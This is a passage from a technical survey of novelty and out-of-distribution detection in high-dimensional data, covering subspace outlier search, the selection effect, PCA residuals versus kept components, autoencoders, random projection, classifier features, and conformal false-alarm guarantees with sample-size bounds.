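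Far novelties cause a different problem, because a classifier does not always get unfamiliar inputs wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy random noise added. They applied Sun's detector with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. In the four models they examined closely, it flagged all 7,200 photographs of everyday objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise. With k = 1, it flagged 1.3% to 1.6% of new images like the training data.

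The same detector flagged 48% to 92% of the simulated images without the added noise, depending on the model, although the classifiers still recognised most of them correctly. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, on which the classifiers did worse. On real images taken from a steeper angle, the model with the most flags was also the most accurate. The noise-free images were unlike the detector's examples, but for a user who wants a warning when the classifier is about to fail, most of those flags are false alarms.

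### Local dimension as a novelty score

The estimators of intrinsic dimension from the previous section can also score a new point. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) applies the Levina–Bickel formula to the distances from the new point to its k nearest examples, with k in place of k − 1. A point away from the data has all its neighbours at nearly the same distance, so its estimated dimension is large. On the wire from before, with examples 0.01 apart, a new point midway between two examples has its four nearest at 0.005, 0.005, 0.015 and 0.015, and its estimated dimension is 1.8. For a point 0.1 off the wire, the four distances lie between 0.1001 and 0.1011, and the estimate is about 200. Doubling every distance leaves the score unchanged, so, like the local outlier factor, it adapts to regions of different density.

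The dimension score's gain over distance is much smaller when the data already have many dimensions. In the earlier example of 5,000 points on a flat 20-dimensional surface, a typical point had to move about 2.4 units off the surface for an even chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same move raises the estimated dimension from about 18 to about 24. With k = 20, the estimate for a normal point has a standard deviation of about 4, so the dimension score detects the move about as well as the distance does.

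Udayangani and colleagues apply the score to road scenes, where a detector must find unexpected objects within an image. They group neighbouring pixels into patches and compare each patch with a small reference set, which takes only on the order of a hundred comparisons. The set contains the training patches with the lowest estimated dimension in each class. It probably leaves out unusual but normal patches, which risks false alarms on them. The score is also so local that it can miss parts of a large object, so they use it only to adjust the classifier's confidence scores. They report that the adjusted scores beat the original ones on three sets of road scenes.

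## Can searching subsets of the features find hidden outliers?

In a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, each personnel record has 302 fields. Age and pay have a correlation of 0.8, and the other 300 fields are independent of both and of one another. A new record shows someone 1.5 standard deviations younger than average who earns 1.5 standard deviations more than average. If the data are Gaussian, about 13% of employees are at least that far from the average age, and about 13% are at least that far from the average pay, so neither value is rare by itself. But only about one employee in 77,000 has a combination of age and pay at least as improbable as this one.

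A detector that uses all 302 fields misses this person, because ordinary variation in the other 300 hides the unusual combination of age and pay. The squared distance from the centre is only 2.5 above average, a tenth of its standard deviation. Even the squared Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the correlation, is only 0.8 standard deviations above average. The record would stand out clearly in age and pay alone, so several methods search for subsets of the features, called subspaces, that reveal outliers.

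### Sparse cells in a grid

Aggarwal and Yu (2005), in *An effective and efficient algorithm for high-dimensional outlier detection*, describe a search that they first proposed in 2001. They cut each feature into φ ranges that hold equal numbers of records, so each range holds a fraction f = 1/φ. One range from each of k features defines a cell. If the features were independent, a cell would hold N·f^k of the N records on average. The sparsity coefficient compares the actual count n with that prediction, in standard deviations:

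S = (n − N·f^k) / √( N·f^k · (1 − f^k) )

With ten ranges per field, we would expect 100 employees in the cell for people in both the youngest tenth and the best-paid tenth if age and pay were independent. The odd employee is almost certainly alone in that cell, which gives S = −9.95. The algorithm reports the records in the non-empty cells with the most negative coefficients.

Finding those cells is hard because each value in a rare combination can be common on its own. Aggarwal and Yu give the example of people under 20 with diabetes, a small overlap between two large groups. A search therefore can't rule out a feature by looking at it alone. Taking 20 features four at a time, with ten ranges each, gives about 48 million cells. On a dataset with 160 features, Aggarwal and Yu's exhaustive search did not finish in a reasonable time.

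They therefore use a genetic algorithm, which represents each cell as a string and recombines and mutates the sparsest cells found so far. The string \*3\*9, for example, fixes range 3 of the second feature and range 9 of the fourth. On the four datasets where exhaustive search finished, the genetic algorithm's best 20 cells were as sparse as those from exhaustive search on three and almost as sparse on the fourth. There is no guarantee that it does as well on larger problems, where it can inspect only a tiny share of the cells.

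The number of features per cell, k, must stay small. Aggarwal and Yu suggest the largest k at which an empty cell would have a coefficient of −3 or lower. With 10,000 records and ten ranges per feature, this gives k = 3. But the algorithm discards empty cells, and at k = 3 a cell with one record has a coefficient of −2.85, so no cell it can report reaches −3.

### The selection effect

The problem is worse for cells defined by three fields. If the fields are independent, the expected count is ten employees per cell, and the chance that a given employee is alone in their cell is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000. But 302 fields form 4.5 million triples, so an ordinary employee is alone in their cell for about 200 triples.

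Any search over many subsets has this selection effect, which Zimek and colleagues call data-snooping bias. A hundred features have 2^100 subsets, about 10^30, of which 161,700 are triples. If a test flags one normal point in 1,000 in each triple, it will flag a typical normal point in about 160 triples by chance. Searching single features causes the same problem when there are many of them. Zimek and colleagues calculate that only 6.7% of Gaussian points stay within three standard deviations of the mean in all of a thousand independent features.

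A designer can still control false alarms by running the whole search on held-out normal examples and using the most extreme result from each to set the threshold. The search will then miss more novelties, because a novel point must be more extreme than the most extreme of many chance results. To be sure of at most 5% false alarms over 161,700 triples of features, the test on each triple should flag no more than about one normal point in three million. Ten thousand examples are too few to locate that threshold unless the designer assumes a shape for the density.

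### Choosing subsets by dependence

Zimek and colleagues recommend choosing a few candidate subsets before knowing which point will be tested. Keller, Müller and Böhm do this in *HiCS* (2012) by looking for subsets whose features depend on one another. They call an outlier non-trivial if the joint density at that point is much lower than the product of its individual features' densities. For the odd employee, it is about 5,000 times lower. If the features in a subset are independent, the joint density equals the product everywhere, so the subset contains no non-trivial outliers and the search can skip it.

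Their algorithm gives each candidate subset a contrast score:

1. Pick one feature of the subset at random. For each of the others, pick a random range that holds a fixed share of the records.
2. Collect the records that fall inside all of these ranges.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the picked feature's distribution among these records with its distribution in the whole dataset.
4. Repeat this, 50 times by default, and average the results.

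If the picked feature is age and the range covers the best-paid tenth of employees, their average age is 1.4 standard deviations above the company average. For two unrelated features, the difference would be close to zero.

The search starts with pairs of features, keeps the few hundred with the highest contrast and extends them one feature at a time. It can therefore miss groups of three or more features whose dependence doesn't show up in any pair. Suppose three yes/no fields always contain an even number of yes answers. Every pair looks independent, but a record with one yes breaks the rule. Keller and colleagues give a similar example and argue that such cases require a very specific arrangement of the data.

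Choosing subsets by the dependence between their features greatly reduces the selection effect. Suppose a detector knew the exact distribution of every pair of fields, and flagged anyone with a pair of values as improbable as the odd employee's age and pay. It would flag about 9% of ordinary employees if it tested all 45,451 pairs, but only one in 77,000 if it tested just age and pay. With 10,000 records, age and pay are easy to identify as the dependent pair, because chance correlations between the unrelated fields would hardly exceed 0.04.

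The last step loses some of this advantage. Keller and colleagues compute the local outlier factor in each of up to 100 selected subsets and average the results. If only one of 100 subsets reveals the outlier, a factor of 5 there raises the average by 0.04. They also tried the maximum but rejected it because it was too sensitive to random fluctuations, which is another example of the selection effect.

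### Choosing features for each point

The subspace outlier degree, defined in *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2009), picks features separately for each point. The method first finds a reference set, the examples that share the most nearest neighbours with the point. It then keeps the features in which the reference set's variance is below 80% of the average across all features. The score is the distance from the point to the reference set's mean, measured in the kept features and divided by their number.

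Searching subsets of the features suits data in which each group of examples agrees on a few features and varies freely in the rest. In one test, 430 points formed a tight cluster in three features, 20 outliers lay outside it, and up to 97 random features hid the difference. A score based on such a search ranked all 20 outliers ahead of the cluster until the data had 80 dimensions. At 100 dimensions, one cluster point appeared among the outliers, in 18th place. The local outlier factor and the angle-based score got much worse as random features were added.

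The test was fairly easy, however. The cluster's variance in its three features was about a thirteenth of the variance in the random ones, so even a reference set picked at random would usually have revealed which features mattered. All the normal points also clustered in the same three features. On career statistics of basketball players, Kriegel and colleagues found no clear advantage over the angle-based score. Both methods ranked Eddy Curry as the most unusual player, partly because he had made 100% of his three-point shots, with only two attempts.

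This method would probably miss the odd employee. It uses all 302 fields to choose the reference set, so the set's members differ in age and pay almost as much as the whole workforce does. Zimek and colleagues call this a vicious circle, because finding the right neighbours requires the right features and vice versa. With a reference set of 20, about 30% of unrelated Gaussian fields, or some 90 here, would also pass the 80% rule by chance.

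Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000), in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?*, also choose a separate projection for each query, but they look at the distances from the query to the other points. In a good projection, a histogram of these distances has two peaks, a small one for the points that resemble the query and a larger one for the rest. They smooth the histogram with a kernel density estimate and widen the bandwidth until only two peaks remain, and then until only one does. The difference between these two bandwidths measures the quality of the projection.

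A genetic algorithm finds the first three to five features, and a greedy search adds the rest one at a time. The genetic algorithm can't start with more because two irrelevant features among those chosen are enough to blur the peaks, leaving nothing to guide the search.

Hinneburg and colleagues hid a cluster of 200 points, close together in 7 of 30 features, among 500 to 2,500 random points. Their method increased the share of cluster points among the 20 nearest neighbours by up to 14% compared with ordinary search. On two real datasets, with 20 queries per class, the share of neighbours from the query's own class rose from 52% to 66% in the best case and did not improve in the worst case.

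These tests evaluate search, which has different requirements from novelty detection. The quality measure is higher for projections in which the query has close neighbours. A novel point looks most ordinary in those projections, so a novelty score computed there would be too low. The subspace outlier degree avoids this bias because it selects features using only the reference set's values.

### Scores from subsets of different sizes

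Two standard Gaussian points are typically about 2 apart in two dimensions and 4.5 apart in ten, so a distance of 4 is large in two dimensions but ordinary in ten. Adding a feature never reduces a Euclidean distance, so a search for the subset with the largest distance always ends with all the features.

Dividing a distance by the square root of the number of features puts the averages for subsets of different sizes on the same scale. But distances vary less relative to their average in larger subsets, so after this correction the most extreme scores tend to come from the smallest subsets. The subspace outlier degree instead divides by the number of features, which Zimek and colleagues consider too simple. Under this method, a point that is off by one unit in each of 4 kept features scores 0.5, while one that is off by one unit in each of 100 scores 0.1.

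A safer correction is to convert each score to its rank among the scores of normal examples in the same subset. Aggarwal and Yu avoid the problem by using subsets of one fixed size. Keller and colleagues average uncorrected scores. Zimek and colleagues think this did no harm in Keller's experiments because the relevant subsets had only two to five features.

### How much does the search help on real data?

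Aggarwal and Yu tested their method on records of heart patients with 279 measurements each, where 14.6% of the patients had rare diagnoses. Of the 85 patients it flagged, 43 had a rare diagnosis, compared with 28 of the 85 patients with the largest nearest-neighbour distances and about 12 expected from a random choice of 85. The method also found a patient recorded as 780 cm tall and weighing 6 kg. The height alone should be enough to reveal the error, but the method divides each feature into ranges that hold equal numbers of patients, so this patient falls in the same range as other tall patients. The grid can therefore reveal the error only when height is combined with another feature.

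Keller and colleagues used eight real datasets, including one of heart patients. The table gives the area under the curve in percent, where random guessing scores 50. The three columns show results for the local outlier factor computed on all the features, on random subsets of them, and on subsets with high contrast.

| Dataset | All features | Random subsets | High-contrast subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
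| Thyroid | 86.2 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic | 86.9 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 78.0 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Glass | 76.9 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 93.5 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Diabetes | 71.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Breast cancer | 56.4 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| Heart patients | 62.9 | 63.5 | 62.3 |
| Average | 76.5 | 77.9 | 80.1 |

The search adds 3.6 points on average, and random subsets alone add 1.4. But the search adds nothing on the heart-patient data, the only dataset with hundreds of features. Keller and colleagues also note that on the radar data their method seems to miss some outliers that are visible in the full space, which hurts most at low false-alarm rates.

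Most of these tests treat a rare class as the outliers. Zimek and colleagues warn that a rare class may form its own cluster, and that a method scores lower when it finds real outliers in the common classes.

Cribeiro-Ramallo, Matteucci and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, object that no earlier subspace search defines what makes a subset important. Under their definition, subsets are drawn at random in such a way that setting all features outside the drawn subset to zero leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. They train a neural network, V-GAN, to generate such subsets and average a standard detector over them. On 42 real datasets, with training only on normal examples, V-GAN's subsets gave significantly better detection than those from HiCS, two other subspace searches and random selection.

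The definition fits data in which each record uses only some of the features. It doesn't fit the personnel records, where every field varies for everyone and setting any field to zero changes the distribution. V-GAN could at best approximate a solution for those records.

Those 42 datasets come from ADBench, a public collection for testing anomaly detectors. ADBench also includes a test that adds irrelevant features. According to *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), detectors trained without labels lose up to about 10% of the area under the curve when there are half as many irrelevant features as original ones. By comparison, the personnel records have 150 irrelevant fields for every relevant one.

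## What novelty is lost when the data is compressed first?

A search over subsets of the features can still use every feature, but designers more often compress the data once, with a fixed rule, and build the detector on the result. They do this because a density estimate needs far fewer examples in two dimensions than in a hundred, so a rule that reduced a hundred measurements to two good summary numbers would make an infeasible estimate practical.

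Let g(x) be the compressed form of a point x. If a normal point and a novel point have the same compressed form, any score computed from that form is the same for both, so the detector accepts both or flags both. Collecting more examples doesn't help. Detection therefore depends on which differences g discards, and designers usually choose g using only normal examples.

### Two thermometers

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the examples vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the principal components. To compress the data, the designer keeps the first few components and drops the rest.

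Suppose two thermometers, a and b, are mounted on a machine. Both average 50 degrees, and they rise and fall together with the load. PCA returns two components, the shared temperature u = (a + b − 100)/√2 and the disagreement v = (a − b)/√2. If u has a standard deviation of 10 and v of 1, u holds 99% of the variance, and almost any rule for choosing components would keep u and drop v.

Now one thermometer fails, and the pair shows 55 and 45. Both values are ordinary on their own, and u is exactly zero, so a detector that uses only u gives this reading the lowest possible novelty score. The residual recovers the fault. It is the distance from a point to the nearest point of the kept subspace,

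residual(x) = |(x − μ) − C Cᵀ (x − μ)|

where μ is the mean and the columns of C are the kept directions. Here it is simply the size of v.

| Reading | Kept component, in standard deviations | Residual, in standard deviations | Distance from the mean, in degrees | Mahalanobis squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 and 58, ordinary | 1.1 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| 55 and 45, faulty thermometer | 0 | 7.1 (flagged) | 7.1 | 50 (flagged) |
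| 85 and 85, overheating | 4.9 (flagged) | 0 | 49.5 (flagged) | 24.5 (flagged) |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 1.96 | 1.96 | 19.6 | 5.99 |

The overheating shows up only in the kept component, and the fault only in the residual. Plain distance misses the fault even without compression, because ordinary changes in load move the readings farther than the fault does. The squared Mahalanobis distance detects both because it divides each component's squared deviation by that component's variance before summing. In hundreds of dimensions, this requires estimating a variance for every component, including those the designer hoped to drop.

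### Which directions reveal anomalies?

In 2020, two groups measured how much evidence of novelty is lost when PCA compresses neural network features. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, used MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, with no defects in the training images. They passed the images through EfficientNet-B4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, took 272 features from a late stage, and fitted one Gaussian per category to detect defects. They then repeated the test with only some of the principal components.

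| Components kept | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 96.7% |
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 93.4% |
| Largest, holding 95% | 87.1% |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 96.1% |
| Smallest, holding 0.1% | 94.5% |
| Smallest, holding 0.01% (15.6 on average) | 89.6% |

The components that held the last 1% of the variance were better for detecting defects than those that held the other 99%. Good products hardly vary along the low-variance components, so even a small deviation there is unusual.

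Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied the 512 features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the novelties. The nine largest components held about 70% of the variance within classes and detected the novelties with an area under the curve of 88.1%. The other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly more than all 512. But a simple classifier recognised the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 94.1% accuracy from the nine largest components and only 20.5% from the rest. Classification accuracy would therefore not reveal that a compression had dropped the components that detect novelties best.

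Later results are more mixed. *MaRS* (2026) found the same pattern in microscope images of tissue, where the ratio of novel to normal squared deviations was 1.64 times as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. But *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared several networks and found that some detect nearly as well with only a few directions, while others need most of them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) proposes that colour changes move the features along high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights least.

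Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate. Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should have given 4.6% false alarms if the features were Gaussian. With a smaller network, the detector flagged 10.1% of new normal images when it used the largest components, 19.3% with all of them and 29.8% with the smallest. Part of the reason is sampling error. With 200 Gaussian examples in 100 dimensions of equal variance, the smallest estimated variance is only about 0.09 of the true value, which inflates that direction's contribution to the squared score about 12 times. *Anchoring the Eigengap* (2026) attributes the failure of Mahalanobis distances on small medical datasets to this effect, and *ReMaD* (2026) drops the low-variance directions to avoid it. There are good reasons both to keep and to drop these directions, and the number of examples probably decides which reasons matter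 more.

The residual avoids much of this difficulty because it gives every dropped direction the same weight. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, tested it on MVTec AD with a single defect-free photograph per category. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels on many kinds of image, to describe each small patch of a photograph by 1,536 numbers. One photograph and 30 rotated copies give about 71,000 patches, enough to fit a subspace that holds 99% of the variance. A new image's score is the average of its highest 1% of patch residuals. The area under the curve was 97.1%, but this result is not due to the residual alone, because DINOv2 is a much stronger network than EfficientNet.

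In principle this score should miss novelties inside the subspace, like the overheating machine. *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026), which fits separate subspaces to clusters of patches, added a penalty for deviations inside the subspace and found no consistent improvement, perhaps because manufacturing defects seldom look like exaggerated versions of normal variation. Overheating can look like that, so the result may not apply to such a machine.

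### Reconstructing novel points too well

Many detectors use an autoencoder instead of PCA and take its reconstruction error as the novelty score. The hope is that a network trained to rebuild normal examples will rebuild novel ones badly.

PCA can perfectly reconstruct points that lie far from the normal data. Any point a = μ + Cz, where μ is the data mean and z is a list of coordinates in the kept subspace, projects onto itself, so its reconstruction error is zero however large z is. For example, if PCA keeps only the direction in which two thermometers agree, a reading of 5,000 degrees on both has no reconstruction error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) uses this argument to prove that perfectly reconstructed anomalies exist at any distance from the normal data, even if the training data contain no anomalies. A nonlinear autoencoder replaces the flat subspace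 with a curved surface. Its training penalises errors only on normal examples, so the surface can extend far beyond them.

Rippel and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers, which rebuilt normal images well in every category. It reached at best 81.8% in detecting defects, even though they helped it by using the test images to set its minimum defect size, while the Gaussian fitted to EfficientNet features reached 95.2%. They suggest that a network trained only on normal images can't learn the features that distinguish defects, because those features hardly vary in its training data.

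### Does it help to preserve distances?

Random projection compresses data by multiplying it by a random matrix, without looking at the examples. Its justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For n points and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into

k ≥ 4 · log n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

dimensions that changes every squared distance between two of the points by at most a fraction ε, and one can find such a map by drawing random matrices. The original dimension doesn't appear in the formula. For a million points and an error of 10%, k is about 11,800. That is a large saving for images with 150,528 coordinates and useless for text embeddings with 768. If an error of 50% is acceptable, k falls to about 660.

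The projection in the lemma roughly preserves distances, so it also preserves their lack of contrast. If the farthest example was 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, it will still be roughly 1.2 times as far away after projection.

Projection also makes novelties harder to detect. For the earlier point with a small shift in each of a thousand measurements, the squared distance from the mean was 5.6 standard deviations above average. Projecting onto 100 random directions keeps about a tenth of the shift's contribution to the squared distance, but the standard deviation falls only to about a third of its former value. The point is then 1.8 standard deviations above average, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate detects it about half the time instead of nearly always. In general, projecting from d to k dimensions multiplies the number of standard deviations by about √(k/d).

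PCA can help when the structure lies in a few directions and the noise is spread over all of them. Vandaele and colleagues show this for measurements of 1,770 genes in cells that develop along branching paths. When each cell is linked to its five nearest neighbours, raw distances produce many links between different branches, and distances after PCA to two dimensions produce far fewer. But in their simulations, common reduction methods started to work at the same threshold where the true neighbours became recognisable in the full data, so compression did not recover a signal hidden by noise.

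A high score for preserving distances can also be misleading. Takaeda (2026), in *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, used artificial data to compare eight methods that reduce 768 dimensions to a two-dimensional map. The usual score is the rank correlation between distances before and after reduction, over all pairs of points. On one dataset, the method with the highest correlation, 0.82, shrank the densest cluster about 93-fold relative to the rest of the map. Most pairs are far apart, so the near pairs that matter to a detector barely affect the correlation.

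Takaeda then drew maps from normal data alone and added anomalies that matched a normal cluster except for a large shift in directions where normal points never vary. With PCA and three other methods, the typical anomaly landed 0.97 to 1.34 times as far from the centre of the map as a typical normal point, so it looked ordinary. Only a commercial method placed the anomalies well outside the normal points, and Takaeda works for the company that sells it. With PCA, the residual should have been enough to detect them without a new method.

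### What classifier labels leave out

A classifier compresses its inputs into features, and its training labels determine what those features keep. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) explains the consequence with a linear model in which each input is x = y·a + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is everything else. Training rewards correct labels and penalises large weights. Weights that respond to s increase the penalty without improving the predicted labels, so training removes them. If a novel input differs from a normal one only in directions perpendicular to a, the two get nearly the same features.

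They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on eight image collections, each from one kind of source, such as tissue slides, satellite images or photographs of food. In six of the eight, the 2,048 features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. The table compares three sets of features, all scored with the Mahalanobis distance. Each entry is the share of normal images that the detector flags as novel when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the novel ones.

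| Features | Novel images from other sources | Unseen classes from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on the labels | 26% | 70% |
| ResNet-50 also trained to imitate DINOv2 | 14% | 59% |
| DINOv2, unchanged | 1% | 81% |

DINOv2 almost always separates a tissue slide from a photograph of a street, but it often fails to separate a familiar type of tissue from an unfamiliar one. The classifier is somewhat better than DINOv2 at detecting unfamiliar tissue and much worse at detecting images that don't show tissue. To make the classifier imitate DINOv2, Yang and colleagues removed whatever distinguished the classes from the DINOv2 features and trained the classifier to predict the rest.

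Their theory assumes that training suppresses the non-class directions for novel images as well as normal ones, but in their measurements the suppression was incomplete. Novel images had larger components in those directions than normal images did in 38 of 40 runs of the ordinary classifier.

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits the features into the principal subspace and the residual that compression would discard. It computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each and rescales both distances by their spread on normal images before adding them. Normal images hardly vary in the residual, so the rescaling magnifies small deviations there. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and 5% false alarms, the share of handwritten digits that the detector missed fell from 31.3% to 2.3%. With ImageNet as the normal data, the average share missed over seven collections fell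 only from 57.1% to 54.6%. On ImageNet-O, a collection chosen because classifiers mistake its images for ImageNet classes, the share missed rose from 64.9% to 74.5%.

The evidence on whether tight classes hurt detection is mixed. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and found that layers with tighter classes detected new classes better, with a correlation of 0.77. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that an extra penalty for loose classes made detection worse. Contrastive training, which helped Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, raised the figure of 26% in the table to 32%. One explanation is that a network has to keep most visible properties to tell apart a hundred or a thousand very different things, but can drop nearly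 all of them to separate six types of tissue.

### Which layers keep novelty visible?

Earlier layers of a network have had less chance to discard information that the labels or the training task don't need. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) tested novelty detection at each layer of ImageNet classifiers. Textures and artificially corrupted photos stood out most in earlier layers, and unseen kinds of object stood out most in the last one. Averaging over layers improved detection of most kinds of novelty. But on SSB-Hard, a collection of classes closely related to ImageNet's, the detector still missed 84% of the novel images at a 5% false alarm rate. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that early layers worked best for tissue slides, where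 fine texture matters.

However, choosing one middle layer is not a safe rule. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of vision networks and found that a single middle layer rarely beat the last. Combinations of three to six layers did better, and the best combination changed with the normal dataset. The paper's method picks the combination whose scores on normal images are most concentrated, so it needs no novel images. With one version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, this cut the average share of missed novelties from 42% to 31%. The share fell from 57% to 26% for textures but rose from 37% to 46% for one collection of scenes. Because the method uses only normal images, it can't take into account which of these changes matters to the user.

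### Testing a compression

The user often does know, and can test a compression before relying on it:

1. List the changes that the detector must catch.
2. Apply each change to held-out normal examples, or collect a few real cases.
3. Compress the examples before and after the change, and compare the movement with the ordinary spread of normal examples.
4. Count how many of the changed examples the detector flags at its actual threshold.

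For the thermometers, the list might contain a drift of 5 degrees in one instrument and a rise of 20 degrees in both. The drift moves the kept component by 0.35 standard deviations and the residual by 3.5. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the kept component flags only 6% of drifted readings, while the residual flags 94%. For the rise, the kept component flags 81% and the residual 5%. A designer who tested only one of these changes could conclude that a single score was enough.

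For images, the list might include blur, sensor noise, a change of colour, pictures from a different source and an unseen class. The test needs to include the last two separately, because DINOv2 features did well on one and badly on the other. The designer can imitate an unseen class without new data by leaving out one normal class, rebuilding the detector and checking whether it flags the missing class.

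## How many examples does a tight boundary need?

With 99 held-out normal examples, a designer can build a detector that raises false alarms on 1% of new normal points in any number of dimensions. But ensuring that it also accepts little besides normal points can take more examples than anyone could collect. The number needed depends on the dimension and on what the designer assumes about the normal region.

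### Ninety-nine examples for a 1% false-alarm rate

A detector can fit any novelty score to all but 99 of its examples, then compute the score for those 99 and the new point. If the new point is normal, all 100 scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. A detector that flags the new point only when it scores highest therefore raises a false alarm with probability 1/100, whatever the dimension or density.

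Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the general rule. With n held-out examples, compute

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and flag the point if p is at or below the target rate. For a normal point, p is equally likely to take any of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. Since p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), a detector with 50 held-out examples and a target of 1% would never flag anything. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) gets around this by using every example both to fit the score and to set the threshold.

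The 1% is an average over all possible held-out sets. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that it follows a Beta distribution. With 99 examples and the threshold at the highest score, the rate exceeds x with probability (1 − x)⁹⁹. About 14% of designers would get a rate above 2%, and 5% would get a rate above 3%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure of a rate below 1% needs 299 held-out examples, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This number is still small, and it does not depend on the dimension.

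Reusing one held-out set for many decisions can also raise the false alarm rate. Fisher's combination test pools the p-values of a batch of new points to check whether the batch contains any novelty. All the p-values depend on the same held-out scores, so their errors don't cancel. Bates and colleagues show that a test designed for 5% false alarms gives 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set.

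The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each kind of normal point, as the earlier example of a line and a square showed. Colombo (2026, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*) notes that no finite sample can give such a local guarantee for every distribution. The new points must also come from the same source as the held-out ones, which is not the case if, for instance, a search picks the new points.

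Limiting false alarms takes few examples because it doesn't require a good novelty score. If the score were a random number, a detector with a 1% false-alarm limit would still flag 1% of normal points, but it would also flag only 1% of novel ones.

### Balls around the examples

In 1980 Devroye and Wise proposed what may be the simplest boundary, which accepts every point within a distance r of some example. *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) writes the accepted region as a union of balls,

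S = B(x₁, r) ∪ B(x₂, r) ∪ … ∪ B(xₙ, r)

This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of r. Choosing r involves the same trade-off as choosing a bandwidth, between flagging new normal points and accepting empty space.

Suppose the normal data fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly. A smaller ball of radius r around a new normal point holds at most a share r^d of the data. The probability that it contains none of the n examples is then at least about e^(−n·r^d), and this is the false-alarm rate. Keeping the rate at 5% requires n·r^d to be at least 3, so

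n ≥ 3 / r^d, or r ≥ (3/n)^(1/d)

When the balls are small compared with the region, their radius shrinks as n^(−1/d), as nearest-neighbour distances do. The first three rows of the table follow from these formulas. The last two also account for most points in a high-dimensional ball being near its surface, where part of every small ball sticks out of the region.

| | d = 2 | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
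| Examples needed for r = 0.5, at least | 12 | 3 million | 4 × 10^30 |
| Examples needed for r = 0.1, at least | 300 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^100 |
| Multiply by this to halve r | 4 | about a million | about 10^30 |
| r with a million examples | 0.0017 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Accepted volume, with the normal region = 1 | about 1 | up to 20 | about 200 million |

With a million examples in 20 dimensions, it is hard to find a radius r that gives both few false alarms and a tight boundary. At r = 0.3, fewer than one new normal point in 28,000 has an example within that distance, so the detector flags nearly everything. At r = 0.7 it raises almost no false alarms, but the volumes of the balls add up to about 800 times that of the normal region. The 5% threshold is r = 0.58.

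In a hundred dimensions, each ball is larger than the whole normal region, and the million balls hardly overlap. The detector could accept a novel point a full radius beyond the edge of the normal data. The designer would not notice, because the false-alarm rate on held-out examples would still be 5%.

The published rate is about the same. According to *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (2019), the distance between the edges of the accepted region and the true one shrinks as (log n / n)^(1/d), provided the true region has no sharp corners and the density inside it stays above some positive minimum. Corners make the constant worse. At a corner of a 20-dimensional cube, only a millionth of a small ball lies inside the cube, so examples are much sparser there. *On standardness and the non-estimability of certain functionals of a set* (2023)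 calls the choice of this constant crucial, because underestimating it slows convergence.

If the data lie on a surface inside the larger space, d in these formulas is the dimension of that surface (the intrinsic dimension), and the table column for that dimension applies. But even with a million examples, a boundary in 20 intrinsic dimensions is loose.

### The convex hull

A detector can also use a boundary that doesn't depend on r. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest convex region that contains them all, and it consists of every weighted average of the examples. If the normal region is convex, the hull lies entirely inside it, so the detector accepts only points in the normal region. But it raises false alarms on normal points outside the hull, and in high dimensions nearly all normal points are outside it.

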